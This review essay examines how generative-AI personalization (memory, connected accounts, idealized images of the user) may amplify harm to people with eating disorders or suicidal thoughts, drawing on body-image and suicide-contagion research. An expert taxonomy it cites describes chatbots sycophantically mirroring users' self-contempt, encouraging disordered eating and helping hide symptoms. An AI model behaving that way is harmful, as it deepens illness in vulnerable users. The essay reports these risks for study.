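# Personalization as an amplifier of harm from generative AI to vulnerable users

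## Personalization, vulnerability and what it means to amplify harm

Generative AI systems write text, make images and hold conversations on request. Their output is personalized when it depends on information about the user, such as a photo, past conversations or a stated goal. Companies personalize output because this often makes it more useful. Clinicians and safety researchers worry that personalization also makes harmful content more harmful, mainly for people with eating disorders or distress about their bodies, but also for people with suicidal thoughts or delusional beliefs.

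Suppose someone asks a chatbot how to get in better shape before the summer. A model with no information about her will give generic advice, such as to move more, eat regular and varied meals, sleep enough and see a doctor before any big change. Now suppose she has uploaded a photo of herself in a swimsuit, has written over several weeks that she feels large beside her friends, and has described the body she wants by July. The answer can now refer to the photo, her friends and the parts of her body she complained about, and treat July as a deadline. An image model can add a picture of her with the body she wants. This personalized answer can be accurate, and many people would prefer it to the generic one, but it may do her much more harm if she is in the early months of an eating disorder.

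The commercial case for personalization rests on comparing answers given with and without stored information about the user. OpenAI's *Dreaming*, which announces a new memory system, shows both kinds of answer to the same questions. Asked what to buy for an underwater flash, ChatGPT without memory gives a checklist for any diver, while ChatGPT with memory names a part that fits the user's own camera. The second answer is plainly better for camera equipment, but personalization becomes a problem when the stored goal is a symptom of an illness.

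### How a model comes to know its user

*Tailored to you* (Akbulut, Breuch and colleagues, 2026), a Google DeepMind study, defines personalization as adapting a system's behaviour to information that it has, or can infer, about an individual. Often, software places a summary of the user beside the question, and the model conditions its answer on both. The information about the user comes from that summary rather than from training. *Evaluating the Hidden Costs of Personalization in Large Language Models* (2026) lists profiles, dialogue histories and inferred preferences among the usual signals.

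These signals differ in their degree of personalization, meaning how much the output depends on the user's own information and how sensitive and lasting that information is. The prompt, which is the text the user types, is at the low end. The user chooses what to put in it, and it stays within the conversation unless the system stores it. An uploaded image may last no longer, but a photo of a body probably discloses more than its owner meant to, and an image model can build its output directly from the photo.

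Memory is a larger step. An AI system stores information about the user and brings it into later conversations, so the user no longer decides, when asking a question, what the model is given. *The Algorithmic Self-Portrait* (Dash, Wu and colleagues, 2026) analysed 2,050 memory entries from 80 ChatGPT users who had obtained their data under European privacy law and donated it. ChatGPT had created 96% of the entries without an explicit request from the user. About half of the entries (52%) recorded psychological information, most often desires such as wishes, aspirations and goals, and 35% of participants had health information stored. The sample was small and nearly three-quarters male, so it is a weak guide to what ChatGPT stores about the young women studied in much of the eating disorder literature.

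Few people will have deliberately chosen whether an assistant remembers them or what it stores. *FORGETMENOT* (Jarin, Le and Markopoulou, 2026) reports that long-term memory is on by default in most of the commercial assistants they reviewed. They also fed invented personas to five assistants and found that the memory visible to users showed, on average, about 20% less than the assistants had stored. The system in OpenAI's announcement composes memories in the background from many conversations, without the user having to ask.

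Connected accounts extend personalization further, to material that the user created for other purposes. OpenAI's *Memory in ChatGPT* lists past chats, saved memories, custom instructions, files and connected apps such as Gmail as possible sources. Woodward's *Gemini introduces Personal Intelligence* (2026) describes a Google feature that draws on Gmail, Photos, YouTube and Search once the user switches it on. Google's *Personal Intelligence* page advertises using the connected photo library to put users and their loved ones into new generated scenes, so generating an image of the user's own body no longer requires uploading a photo.

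Inference is at the top of the scale, because the system concludes something the user never provided. It is more a step that can follow any of the other sources than a source of its own. In a mild example of a wrong inference, Woodward writes that hundreds of photos from a golf course might lead Gemini to treat a man as a golf lover when he is there to be with his son. A wrong guess about dieting would do more harm, and Woodward writes that Gemini aims not to make proactive assumptions about health. Inference can also protect users. OpenAI's *Our approach to age prediction* (2026) describes a model that uses activity patterns and account details to estimate whether a user is under 18, and then limits content that promotes extreme beauty standards, unhealthy dieting or body shaming.

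The ordering is rough because one photo in a prompt can be more sensitive than a year of stored memories about cameras. A policy based only on the route by which a system gets information would not account for this.

### Who is vulnerable, and to what

A vulnerable user is a person for whom given content carries a higher than usual risk of harm. The reason may be a lasting trait, such as a diagnosis, a past illness or strong perfectionism. It may also be a temporary state, such as a relapse or a suicidal crisis, or a circumstance, such as a long wait for treatment or a sport in which judges score bodies. Age does not fit neatly into these categories, since it changes slowly and affects both how people interpret advice and who looks after them, but companies and clinicians treat it as a reason for extra care.

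Stored information captures some kinds of vulnerability better than others. Personality psychologists describe a continuum from passing states to stable traits, with a person's goals and plans in between. Dash and colleagues applied this scheme to their memory entries and found that nearly 90% of the psychological entries recorded desires or intentions, while about 20% recorded emotions or perceptions (an entry could fall into several categories). A system with this pattern of memories could well retain a user's wish to be thinner for months but lose the fact that the user expressed it during a terrible week.

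This matters most clearly for eating disorders. *Global, regional, and national burdens of eating disorders from 1990 to 2021* describes them as psychiatric disorders that usually involve excessive preoccupation with food, a distorted perception of weight and body size, and emotional and social difficulties. Anorexia nervosa combines severe restriction of food with an intense fear of gaining weight. Bulimia nervosa involves recurrent overeating followed by attempts to compensate for it, while binge eating disorder involves recurrent overeating without regular compensation. Some people fit none of these diagnoses exactly, and people who are not visibly thin can have a severe restrictive disorder.

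Lai, Lai and colleagues (2025), in *Systematic Review and Meta‐Analysis of Mortality in Patients With Anorexia Nervosa*, pooled 22 studies and found about five times as many deaths among patients with anorexia as in the general population of the same age and sex (a ratio of 5.06, with a 95% confidence interval from 3.47 to 7.38). Suicide accounted for 21% of the deaths and heart problems for 19%. Most of the studies came from specialist clinics, which probably see sicker patients. *Mortality and hospital admissions in people with eating disorders*, which used an English cohort drawn from primary care records, reports lower figures. The death rate was about 3.5 times that of the comparison group for anorexia and about twice for all eating disorders together, with no clear increase for bulimia.

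Most people who are ill, or becoming ill, do not present themselves as patients. Eating disorders usually begin in adolescence or early adulthood. In *Why Young People With Eating Disorder Symptoms Do Not Seek Help*, Stadler, Moessner and colleagues (2025) screened 9,796 people aged 12 to 25 through German schools. About 13% reported substantial symptoms on a questionnaire, which is a lower bar than a diagnosis. Of these, 77.3% had sought no professional help for any mental health problem. *Screening, assessment and diagnosis in the eating disorders* cites a similar pooled estimate from 14 earlier studies, in which 23.2% sought treatment. It adds that many were more likely to receive treatment for weight loss than for an eating problem. This is directly relevant to chatbots, because these people had asked for help losing weight, which their disorder drove them to do.

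Clinicians explain part of this with the term ego-syntonic, which describes symptoms that fit a person's values and sense of self. *How well does Anorexia Nervosa fit with personal values* gives the example of someone who values discipline, believes she achieves more of it by restricting food, and takes her low weight as proof. *The Egosyntonic Nature of Anorexia* (Gregertsen, Mandy and Serpell, 2017) reviews a study in which 18 patients wrote to their anorexia twice, once as a friend and once as an enemy. Patients thanked it for security, confidence and a feeling of mastery in the friendly letters, but in the hostile ones they described being tricked and taken over, often by the same features. A contributor to *Modernising the Mental State Examination*, writing about his own illness, recalls that his behaviours "felt entirely logical" and served his goals for weight and shape.

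Estimates of how common this is vary with the group studied. *Resistance to treatment in eating disorders* cites a study in which 63% of 108 inpatients with anorexia denied being ill. Among people with symptoms who had never had treatment, *Perspectives on barriers to treatment engagement of people with eating disorder symptoms* found that only 11 responses, about a fifth, expressed a wish to keep the symptoms. Stadler and colleagues point to earlier work in which stigma and shame were the most frequent barriers. So some people hide a problem they recognize, while others don't believe they have one. A chatbot receives much the same message from both groups, a sincerely stated goal with nothing to mark it as a symptom. Clinicians consulted for *Food Noise & False Safety* (2026) warned that patients whose disorder fits their sense of identity avoid ordinary care and may look to AI for support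 that does not challenge them.

### What the experts fear

Winecoff and Klyman (2025), in *From Symptoms to Systems*, set out to map the ways in which generative AI might harm such people. They interviewed 15 clinicians, researchers and advocates with expertise in eating disorders, for 30 to 60 minutes each, coded the transcripts and returned the draft results to the experts for correction. The outcome was a taxonomy of seven risks:

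1. Giving generalized advice on diet and health.
2. Encouraging disordered behaviours.
3. Supporting the concealment of symptoms.
4. Creating thinspiration, meaning images or text that encourage people to pursue extreme thinness.
5. Reinforcing negative self-beliefs and comparisons with others.
6. Promoting excessive focus on the body.
7. Perpetuating narrow views of who develops an eating disorder.

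The first item complicates any simple claim that personalization is the danger. Christine Peat, who directs a national centre on eating disorders, told the interviewers that a chatbot may repeat sound official guidance on weight loss with no way of knowing whether the person asking has an eating disorder. Brittany Matheson, a Stanford psychologist, observed that a doughnut might be a bad breakfast for someone with diabetes but the healthiest available choice for someone with anorexia. The fault in these cases is too little information about the user. Clinicians routinely personalize their answers, using history, tone and body language to decide whether a question about food is innocent, and then addressing the worry behind it as much as the question.

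In other parts of the taxonomy, the danger comes from personalization itself. The experts thought that people could once dismiss a magazine's ideal as remote from their own lives, and that an image generator removes this defence by producing an idealized body with the user's own height, hair, age and ethnicity. Under the fifth heading, they feared that a model would mirror a user's contempt for herself. Winecoff and Klyman connect this with sycophancy, a model's tendency to agree with or please the user at the expense of accuracy or the user's interests. They also distinguish between people whose ordinary questions drift into such exchanges and people who deliberately use a chatbot as a tool for the disorder, and personalization could serve both groups.

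The interviews have clear limits as evidence. Winecoff and Klyman state that they have no data on how common or severe these risks are in real systems. They recruited first through their own networks and chose not to interview people as patients. When Erin McAweeney, of the network analysis company Graphika, imagined users editing images of an already thin idol to match a community's ideal, she said it would increase the harm "tenfold". This was an informed opinion that the harm would be much greater, but nobody had compared the effects of the edited and unedited images.

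### Amplification as a difference between differences

An experiment that shows one group a harmful personalized message and another a harmful generic one may overstate how much personalization amplifies harm, because personalization may have an effect of its own. Seeing any altered picture of oneself, even a harmless one, might make a person more self-conscious, and that discomfort would look like extra harm from the harmful content.

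Amplification therefore needs a stricter definition: the extra harm that harmful content does when it is personalized, beyond what the harmful content and personalization each do alone. Statisticians call this an interaction, and estimating it takes four conditions:

amplification = (personalized harmful − personalized neutral) − (generic harmful − generic neutral)

The first bracket is the effect of harmful content when it is personalized, and the second is its effect when it is not. Suppose researchers randomly assign people to the four conditions and record how much each group's body dissatisfaction rises. The scores below are invented.

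| Content shown | Typical users | Vulnerable users |
|---|---|---|
| Personalized, harmful | 7 | 16 |
| Personalized, neutral | 1 | 2 |
| Generic, harmful | 3 | 6 |
| Generic, neutral | 0 | 0 |
| **Amplification** | (7 − 1) − (3 − 0) = **3** | (16 − 2) − (6 − 0) = **8** |

For typical users, the obvious experiment would have shown a difference of 4 points (7 minus 3). One of those points comes from personalization alone, so the amplification is 3. For vulnerable users the amplification is 8, so vulnerability increases it by 5.

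Of the 5 points that vulnerability adds to the amplification, only 2 reflect a particular sensitivity to harmful content being personal. The other 3 reflect a stronger reaction to harmful content in general. Vulnerable users in the table respond twice as strongly to generic harmful content (6 against 3), so they would show more amplification in points even if personalization multiplied everyone's response by the same factor. Among typical users, personalization doubles the effect of harmful content from 3 to 6, an amplification of 3. The same doubling would take vulnerable users from 6 to 12, an amplification of 6. All 5 points matter for deciding whom to protect, while the search for a psychological mechanism should focus mostly on the 2.

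Personalization can also have no effect on harm, or reduce it. A harmful message that makes it obvious how much it draws on the user's history might seem creepy and lose its force. Comparing personalized and unpersonalized versions isolates the effect of personalization only if the harmful content is otherwise equal. If the personalized text is also longer, more specific or better written, the experiment measures the effects of those differences too.

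### Three ways to raise total harm

Amplification concerns what happens when one person meets one piece of harmful content. Personalization can raise the total in two further ways, by making a model more likely to produce harmful content in the first place and by bringing the user back for more. As a first approximation the three multiply:

total harm = number of exposures × chance that each is harmful × effect of each harmful exposure

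In another invented example, a user has 20 conversations a month about food with a generic chatbot. 5% of them contain a harmful answer, and each harmful answer does 2 units of harm, for a monthly total of 2. With a personalized chatbot, she has 30 conversations a month, 10% contain a harmful answer, and each harmful answer does 4 units of harm, for a total of 12. The total is six times as large, although no single factor has more than doubled.

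The factors can also move in opposite directions. In a test reported in *Safer for Whom* (Wang, Chu and colleagues, 2026), high-risk answers were about twice as common when questions from an eating disorder forum came without a short biography of the user, which suggests that information about a user can lower the middle term. If it halved the chance in the example to 2.5% and the other two terms kept their personalized values, the total would be 3 units. The user would end the month worse off than with the generic chatbot, even though each answer would be safer by the measure most evaluations use.

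Exposure also needs its own term because people change with repeated use whether or not the system is personalized. Akbulut and colleagues had 992 people talk to a chatbot about their relationships every day for five days. Some used a model that drew on earlier sessions or an intake survey, and others used one without that information. Most changes in how close, competent or useful the chatbot seemed came from repetition, although personalization did affect some attitudes and behaviour around seeking advice and sharing information. These outcomes do not measure harm, but researchers who followed only users of a personalized product could easily have mistaken the effects of familiarity for effects of personalization.

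Multiplying the terms is a simplification, since the tenth harmful answer may do less harm than the first, or much more. The larger practical problem is that researchers rarely measure more than one term at a time. Experiments that show people filtered versions of their own faces fix the number of images in advance and measure the effect of each. Tests of whether stored memories make a chatbot more compliant measure the chance of a bad answer, usually without a human reader. Studies of feeds count exposures but often can't isolate the effect of any one of them. If one of these designs finds that its term has doubled, total harm doubles only if the other two terms stay the same.

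## How idealized images and stories of other people affect viewers

Psychologists have studied idealized images of other people for decades, first in magazines and on television and later on social media. Almost all of these images are the same for every viewer, so the research estimates the effect of harmful content that is not personalized, which is the second bracket of the amplification formula. A few studies also varied how much the person in the picture resembled the viewer, or how attainable that person's looks seemed. Personalization can increase both, so these studies are the closest possible test of it without using the viewer's own image.

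### From seeing an image to acting on it

The usual explanation starts with the social psychologist Leon Festinger, who proposed in 1954 that people have a drive to evaluate themselves. In his account, they prefer objective measures, but where none exists they judge themselves against other people, which is called social comparison. Runners can time themselves with a stopwatch, but there is no objective measure of attractiveness. Festinger also expected people to compare themselves with others fairly like them, since a beginner at chess learns little about her own ability by losing to a grandmaster. Psychologists call a comparison upward when the other person seems better off and downward when the other person seems worse off.

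The theory implies a sequence in which a viewer sees a photo of an idealized body, compares her own body with it, feels worse and then acts on the feeling, for example by dieting. The sequence can stop at any step. She may not compare herself with the photo, may be content with the comparison, or may feel bad for ten minutes and do nothing.

*Best Version of Yourself?* (2025) tested most of this sequence with "That Girl" videos, a TikTok genre in which women present perfectly organized days of exercise, healthy food and productive work. Of 76 women, 40 watched four minutes of these videos and 36 watched nature videos. Mood worsened and intentions to diet rose among the women who watched "That Girl" videos. Of these 40 women, 25 judged the people in the videos to be more perfect than themselves, and only those 25 became less satisfied with their bodies and more inclined to diet. This fits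 the idea that comparison causes the harm, but the women made that judgement after watching, when some may already have felt worse.

Castellanos Silva and Steins (2023), in *Social media and body dissatisfaction in young adults*, showed 226 people three minutes of Instagram images. Body dissatisfaction rose among those who saw idealized bodies and fell among those who saw a varied set that included larger bodies, skin conditions and disabilities. The effect depended on how inclined people were to compare themselves upward. But the researchers found no significant evidence that comparisons of sexual attractiveness explained the difference between the groups. Researchers have weaker evidence about the mental process behind the effect than about its link to people's tendency to compare themselves.

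An upward comparison can make people feel better or worse about themselves, and the psychologist Thomas Mussweiler's selective accessibility model offers an account of when each happens. In this model, a person first forms a quick impression of being similar to or different from the other person. She then searches her memory for evidence that fits this impression and judges herself by what she recalls. Suppose a woman sees a photo of a fast runner. If she first sees herself as similar to the runner, she may recall her own good runs and feel fitter, which psychologists call assimilation. If she first sees herself as different, she may recall the weeks when she stayed at home and feel less fit, which they call contrast.

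In an experiment by Mussweiler, students looked for either similarities or differences in pictures before hearing about another student who had settled into university well or badly. Heger and Ehrenberg (2025) report in *Beware to compare* that students who had looked for similarities rated their own adjustment higher after hearing about the well-adjusted student, while those who had looked for differences showed the opposite pattern. Heger and Ehrenberg then asked 160 young women to find similarities or differences between two halves of a jungle scene, and showed them photos of either very attractive or moderately attractive women. The photos of very attractive women lowered participants' ratings of their own bodies, and it made no difference whether they had looked for similarities or differences. But the jungle task suggested similarity only weakly, so the result is little evidence of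 how viewers would respond to a picture of someone with their own hair and build.

Contrast also seems to be the normal response outside Mussweiler's experiments. A 2018 review of more than 60 years of social comparison research by Gerber and colleagues found that people usually judged themselves more harshly after an upward comparison. Assimilation occurred only when researchers encouraged it, and even then it was weak.

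### How large the effect is

Researchers have pooled studies of idealized bodies several times and found effects ranging from almost none to moderate. They report these effects either as d, the difference between two groups in standard deviations, or as r, a correlation. When d is corrected for small samples, it is called g. By convention, a d of 0.2 is small, 0.5 is medium and 0.8 is large.

*The role of the media in body image concerns among women* (Grabe, Ward and Hyde, 2008) found small to moderate effects, supporting the common belief that thin models harm women's body image. Two later analyses reached more sceptical conclusions. One was a review of more than 200 studies by the psychologist Christopher Ferguson, and the other was *Media Effects of Experimental Presentation of the Ideal Physique* (Hausenblas, Campbell and colleagues, 2014), which analysed laboratory experiments. *Have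 You Taken the A4 Challenge?* (Jackson, Ye and colleagues, 2021) summarizes both. Research then moved to social media, where *Social media, body image, and the question of causation* (de Valle and colleagues, 2021) and *A Meta-Analysis of the Effects of Social Media Exposure to Upward Comparison* (McComb, Vanman and Tobin, 2023) again found clear average effects. In the table, positive numbers mean worse body image.

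| Analysis | Studies | Viewers in general | Viewers already at risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grabe and colleagues | 77 experiments and surveys | d = 0.28 | – |
| Ferguson | Over 200 experiments and surveys | r = 0.07 (d about 0.14) | r = 0.26 (d about 0.54), women dissatisfied with their bodies |
| Hausenblas and colleagues | 33 laboratory experiments | d = 0.03 | d = 0.34, groups at risk of an eating disorder |
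| de Valle and colleagues | 24 experimental samples, social media | g = 0.61 | – |
| McComb and colleagues | 48 articles on experiments, social media | g = 0.31 | – |

An effect of 0.31 means that if one person were picked at random from those who saw idealized images and one from the comparison group, the first would have the worse body image about 59% of the time, compared with 50% by chance. McComb and colleagues also found effects of around 0.2 on self-esteem, well-being, and symptoms of depression and anxiety.

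Part of the disagreement comes from what the idealized images were compared with. De Valle and colleagues got their large figure by comparing the images with content unrelated to appearance, and the figure shrank when they removed outlying studies. Hausenblas and colleagues included only experiments that measured people before and after viewing, which guards against mistaking existing differences between groups for effects of the images.

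A difference between groups can come from a change in the comparison group alone. In the "That Girl" experiment, the two groups diverged in body satisfaction mainly because the women who watched nature videos became more satisfied. McComb and colleagues found a smaller gap in experiments whose comparison group saw people who were worse off (0.16) than in those whose comparison group saw neutral content (0.27). The theory would predict the opposite, since seeing people who are worse off should make viewers feel better. Any picture of a person may make viewers think about their own looks, but these studies weren't designed to test that.

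Researchers also dispute how many null results went unpublished. Many of the experiments are small. *Examining the availability/findability of stimuli employed in social media and body image* reports that the experiments pooled by de Valle and colleagues had between 47 and 501 participants. Small studies that find little are the easiest to leave unpublished. McComb and colleagues checked for this bias in several ways. Smaller studies tended to report larger effects, and one statistical test suggested publication bias while another did not. Adding estimates for the studies that seemed to be missing reduced their overall effect, across all outcomes, from 0.24 to 0.18.

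The more serious doubt is whether the effect lasts. In most experiments, participants look at images for a few minutes and report their feelings immediately afterwards. De Valle and colleagues pooled ten samples followed over time and found a correlation of only about 0.08 between more social media use and worse body image. These studies measured social media use in general, including messages from friends and videos of dogs, so they could easily miss an effect of idealized bodies. The weak correlation could also mean that the laboratory effect fades. *Bodies on Display*, a review of research on girls and young women, found only four studies that followed people over time. It also warns that girls who already dislike their bodies may seek out idealized images. The evidence supports a small immediate drop in body image for the average viewer, but it is much less certain that many such drops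 add up to lasting dissatisfaction, let alone an eating disorder.

Studies of social comparison report much larger correlations than Ferguson's 0.07, but they measure the habit of comparing oneself with others, whereas Ferguson's figure is for exposure to media. Bonfanti, Melchiori and colleagues (2025), in *The association between social comparison in social media, body image concerns*, pooled 83 studies with 55,440 participants. The more people compared themselves with others online, the more concerned they were about their bodies (r = 0.454) and the more eating disorder symptoms they had (r = 0.36). *Social Comparison and Its Association With Disordered Eating Symptoms* (2026) pooled 305 studies and found an association of similar strength, which was stronger for upward comparisons and for comparisons about eating. Constant comparison may lead to an eating disorder, but it is also something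 people with eating disorders do, so the correlation would be high even if images had no effect.

### Why averages mislead

Both sceptical analyses found small average effects but larger ones among vulnerable viewers. Ferguson's correlation was 0.07 overall but 0.26 among women already dissatisfied with their bodies. Hausenblas and colleagues' effect on body dissatisfaction was 0.03 overall but 0.34 in groups at risk of an eating disorder. General samples became very slightly more satisfied. An older analysis by Groesz and colleagues (2002), *The effect of experimental presentation of thin media images on body satisfaction*, had already found stronger effects in viewers under 19 and in those for whom thinness was a sensitive subject.

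An average effect near zero can hide opposite effects on different viewers. *Does Media Literacy Mitigate Risk* notes that some viewers are unaffected by thin models or even feel better after seeing them. Jackson and colleagues suggest that a woman who resembles the ideal may feel better because she finds the picture flattering.

The communication researchers Patti Valkenburg and Jochen Peter organized such findings in *The Differential Susceptibility to Media Effects Model* (2013). In their model, a person's disposition (such as temperament or mood), stage of development, and social surroundings can each affect both which media they choose and how strongly they respond. A girl who dislikes her body may look at more pictures of thin women and also be hurt more by each one. Her response then influences what she looks at next.

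In *Social Media Use and Adolescents' Self-Esteem* (2021), Valkenburg and colleagues later followed 387 adolescents for three weeks and estimated how social media use affected each one's self-esteem. The effect was absent or very small for 88%, positive for 4% and negative for 8%, so a single average would have misrepresented almost all of the 8%.

These studies contain little data on the most vulnerable people. McComb and colleagues excluded studies of clinical populations. They found no difference by age or gender, but their samples contained few adolescents, older people or men, so they could have missed one. The "at risk" groups in the other analyses were mostly women with high scores on a questionnaire. Someone in the first months of anorexia may react more strongly than these groups did, or may respond with determination rather than distress.

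### Similarity and attainability

A personalized image generator can show a user someone of her own age, build and ethnicity, and present that person's appearance as the result of a plan she could start tomorrow. Psychological theories conflict on whether this makes comparison worse. Abraham Tesser argued that being outdone hurts more when the other person is close, as when a classmate on the same course wins a scholarship. Mussweiler's model predicts that feeling similar to the other person should make the comparison less painful or even encouraging.

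Evidence is mixed on whether similarity to the viewer strengthens these effects. In Gerber and colleagues' review, upward comparisons lowered people's ratings of their abilities and performance more when the other person was close to them. For appearance, the most direct test is Brown and Tiggemann's *Attractive celebrity and peer images on Instagram* (2016). They showed 138 female students pictures of celebrities, equally attractive unknown women, or travel destinations. Compared with the travel pictures, the pictures of celebrities and unknown women worsened mood and increased body dissatisfaction about equally. However, the "peers" were strangers to the students, so the experiment tested ordinariness more than closeness.

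Real acquaintances may matter more than people in the media. PsyPost's *Peer pressure trumps ‘thin’ ideals in the media* (2013) reports research by Ferguson and colleagues in which peers influenced teenage girls' dissatisfaction with their bodies more than television or social media did. But peers can also tease, compete and approve, so the finding does not isolate the effect of seeing a similar body. In another indirect comparison, from McComb and colleagues, participants in some experiments viewed preselected images of impressive strangers, while those in others browsed their own accounts, where they would see people they knew. The effects were about the same size.

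In an experiment, Jackson and colleagues photographed the same ten thin students in two ways to change what viewers noticed about their bodies. In one set of photographs, the students took part in a Chinese social media challenge that displays a narrow waist. In another, they posed as if they had just passed an exam. A third set showed students of average size in the exam pose. The 205 women who each viewed one of these sets were also students, so all three sets showed peers. On average, none of the sets changed how satisfied the viewers were with their own bodies.

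Women who were already dissatisfied with their bodies became somewhat more dissatisfied after seeing the waist challenge, but not after seeing the exam photos, even when the bodies were equally thin. However, Jackson and colleagues analysed each group separately, and the coefficients (0.18 for the challenge, 0.09 and 0.07 for the others) are close enough that chance could explain the difference. The results therefore don't show that a picture has to invite comparison before it hurts a vulnerable viewer. Existing dissatisfaction also accounted for only about 1% of the variation in how women felt after seeing the challenge.

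Role models can improve people's view of themselves when their success seems attainable. In *Superstars and Me* (1997), Penelope Lockwood and Ziva Kunda had accounting students read about an outstanding student in the final year of their programme. First-year students, who still had time to achieve something similar, rated themselves more highly afterwards, but final-year students, who could see that they had missed their chance, did not.

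Before-and-after pictures of people who became fit may affect what viewers intend to do about their own bodies. In *The impact of viewing thinness and fitness transformation images*, Pan, Zeng and colleagues (2025) randomly assigned 137 women to see either pairs of "before" and "after" images or single images, with either a thin or a fit body as the ideal. Four times a day for a week, each woman looked at an image on her phone for five seconds and then answered questions. Compared with single images of fit bodies, transformations to fitness increased intentions to diet, exercise and binge eat. The increase in intentions to binge eat is hard to explain as inspiration. Transformations to fitness did not affect body dissatisfaction or emotions, and transformations to thinness had no such effect on intentions. Some of these results may be due to chance, because the study tested several outcomes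 with only about 34 women in each group.

Even so, Pan and colleagues' result shows a weakness in how most of this research measures harm. Encouragement helped Lockwood and Kunda's first-year students, who wanted to become better accountants, but it harms someone whose goal is extreme thinness. A woman with an eating disorder who sees an attainable thin body may feel hopeful, report a good mood and no increase in dissatisfaction, and decide to eat less. In an experiment that measured only her feelings, the image would appear harmless or even beneficial.

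### How thin bodies come to look normal

Images can also change what viewers perceive, even without upward comparison. After someone stares at a moving waterfall, still rocks beside it seem to drift upwards because the visual system has adapted to the motion. Similarly, people tend to see an average body as larger after viewing many thin bodies, and as smaller after viewing many large ones.

Bould, Carnegie and colleagues (2018), in *Effects of exposure to bodies of different sizes on perception*, tested whether seeing other people's bodies changes how viewers perceive their own. They digitally widened or narrowed existing photographs of ten women, so each group saw the same people at a different width. Participants spent 15 minutes on a memory task that made them attend to the pictures, then looked in a mirror and rated their own size. The first study had 90 women, and the second recruited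 96 who were unusually dissatisfied with their bodies. Across both studies, women who saw the unaltered or widened bodies perceived themselves as smaller and felt more satisfied than those who saw the narrowed ones.

Most of the change in satisfaction was an improvement. In the second study, satisfaction on a ten-point scale rose from 4.20 to 5.25 after women saw the widened bodies and from 3.85 to 4.32 after they saw the unaltered ones, but hardly changed after they saw the narrowed ones (3.72 to 3.81). Bould and colleagues suggest that women see so many thin bodies in ordinary life that 15 more minutes add little. The difference in satisfaction was still detectable a day later, though less clearly after statistical adjustment, but the change in perceived size had disappeared. Participants may have guessed the study's purpose, which the researchers did not check. Participants could eat chocolates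 while they waited, and the groups did not clearly differ in how much they ate, so this experiment provides no evidence that the change in perception affected behaviour.

Bould and colleagues also describe two earlier experiments, with only 14 and 16 participants, that used altered photos of the participants and of other people. After seeing thinner versions, participants picked a thinner-than-actual photo as the accurate picture of themselves, and it made little difference whose body they had seen. If that holds in larger samples, personalization would not amplify adaptation.

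### Stories about suicide

Research on suicide can measure deaths, while body image research mostly relies on questionnaires. *Association between suicide reporting in the media and suicide* (Niederkrotenthaler et al., 2020) pooled studies that compared suicide rates before and after news coverage. In the weeks after the media reported a celebrity's suicide, the number of suicides rose by 13% (95% confidence interval 8% to 18%). When reports named the method, deaths by that method rose by 30%.

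These studies cannot show whether the people who died had seen the reports. But deaths by the reported method rose, which makes coincidence less likely, because a general increase in despair would not be expected to raise deaths by that method in particular. Each additional article of general reporting on suicide had no detectable effect. The contrast with reporting on celebrity suicides does not fit a simple rule that the most similar person has the greatest influence, since few readers live like celebrities. However, celebrities receive far more coverage, and many people feel they know them.

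Identification, the sense of sharing a character's feelings and point of view, may matter more than outward similarity. *Determining the effects of films with suicidal content* (Benedikt Till and colleagues, 2015) reports a laboratory experiment in which 95 adults watched either a film whose main character dies by suicide or a film that ended differently. Suicidal thoughts increased after the suicide film among viewers who had scored comparatively high on them beforehand, and the increase was associated with stronger identification with the character. The experiment did not control how strongly viewers identified with the character, so their existing state of mind might explain both the identification and the increase.

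Identification may also help people. In *Role of media reports in completed and prevented suicide* (2010), Niederkrotenthaler and colleagues analysed 497 Austrian press reports and found that suicide rates tended to fall after stories about people who had considered suicide but had not acted on it. They called this the Papageno effect, after the character in Mozart's *The Magic Flute* whom three boys talk out of killing himself. Later randomized trials support part of the claim. *Effects of media stories of hope and recovery* (2022), also by Niederkrotenthaler and colleagues, pooled these trials and found that such stories reduced suicidal thoughts by about 0.22 standard deviations in people with some existing vulnerability. The stories had no clear effect on willingness to seek help.

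If a personalized system tells a story about someone who shares the reader's age and troubles, the reader could be led to imitate the character's death or the character's way of coping. The resemblance is therefore not harmful in itself, and the story's ending matters at least as much.

### From other people's images to one's own

Some of these findings probably carry over to images of oneself. People who are already unhappy with their bodies react more strongly to generic images, and there is no obvious reason a picture of their own face would reverse this. A brief exposure will probably have a modest immediate effect on most people, and studies that measure mood but not intentions will probably miss some of the harm.

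These experiments don't show how much personalization amplifies harm, because none of them compared personalized and generic versions of both harmful and neutral content. The studies of similarity also don't settle whether it increases or reduces the harm. Besides, an idealized picture of the viewer differs from a picture of someone very similar to her. She can attribute the difference between herself and a model to genes, lighting or a personal trainer. She has fewer such explanations for her own altered photo, because almost the only difference left to notice is the one the software introduced.

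Mussweiler's model allows two opposite reactions to that photo. The viewer may see the picture as herself and feel more attractive, or she may focus on the altered waist or jaw and feel that her real one is wrong. She may also have the first reaction while looking at the screen and the second when she next looks in a mirror. She is then comparing herself with an altered version of herself, which psychologists study as self-discrepancy rather than as comparison with other people.

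## Idealized images of the user's own face and body

In 1987, the psychologist E. Tory Higgins set out self-discrepancy theory, which distinguishes the actual self, the qualities a person believes she has, from the ideal self, the qualities she would like to have. Self-discrepancy is the gap she perceives between the two, and Higgins expected a wider gap to bring more disappointment and sadness. Someone who once hoped to be a concert pianist and now plays at weddings may feel sad about it without comparing herself to any other pianist. Higgins also described an "ought" self, the qualities a person thinks she should have, and linked falling short of it to guilt and anxiety.

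People often have only a vague idea of how their ideal self would look. A woman might want to be slimmer or have clearer skin without being able to picture the result. A beauty filter shows it to her by finding the eyes, nose and jaw in a camera image and changing them by preset rules, fast enough to follow a moving face. An image model can go further, because it works from a photo and a written request and can change almost anything in the picture while keeping her recognizable. If she asks to look fitter, the model also has to fill in details she never mentioned, such as the shape of her shoulders and the texture of her skin, so the ideal it shows her is more precise than the one she had in mind.

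Image models tend to fill in unspecified details flatteringly. *Erasing 'Ugly' from the Internet* (2025) found that they favoured younger faces and fairer skin. In *Perceptions of AI-generated profile pictures* (2026), American adults rated AI-generated headshots as higher in quality than professional photos of the same people. *Generative AI Produces and Transmits Beauty Bias* (2026) reports average attractiveness ratings of 5.75 out of 7 for a set of generated faces and 2.99 for real ones, although the researchers had picked those generated faces for their looks. People who saw the generated faces then judged photographs of real candidates more harshly, but seeing retouched versions of real faces did not clearly have this effect. These ratings all concern other people's faces, but a user who asks only for a tidy headshot may well receive an idealized image of herself.

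### From recognition to the wish to change

An altered photo can do harm in the way the theory suggests only if the user recognizes herself in it and thinks she could look that way. She then has to compare her real appearance with the photo, dislike how she compares and want to change.

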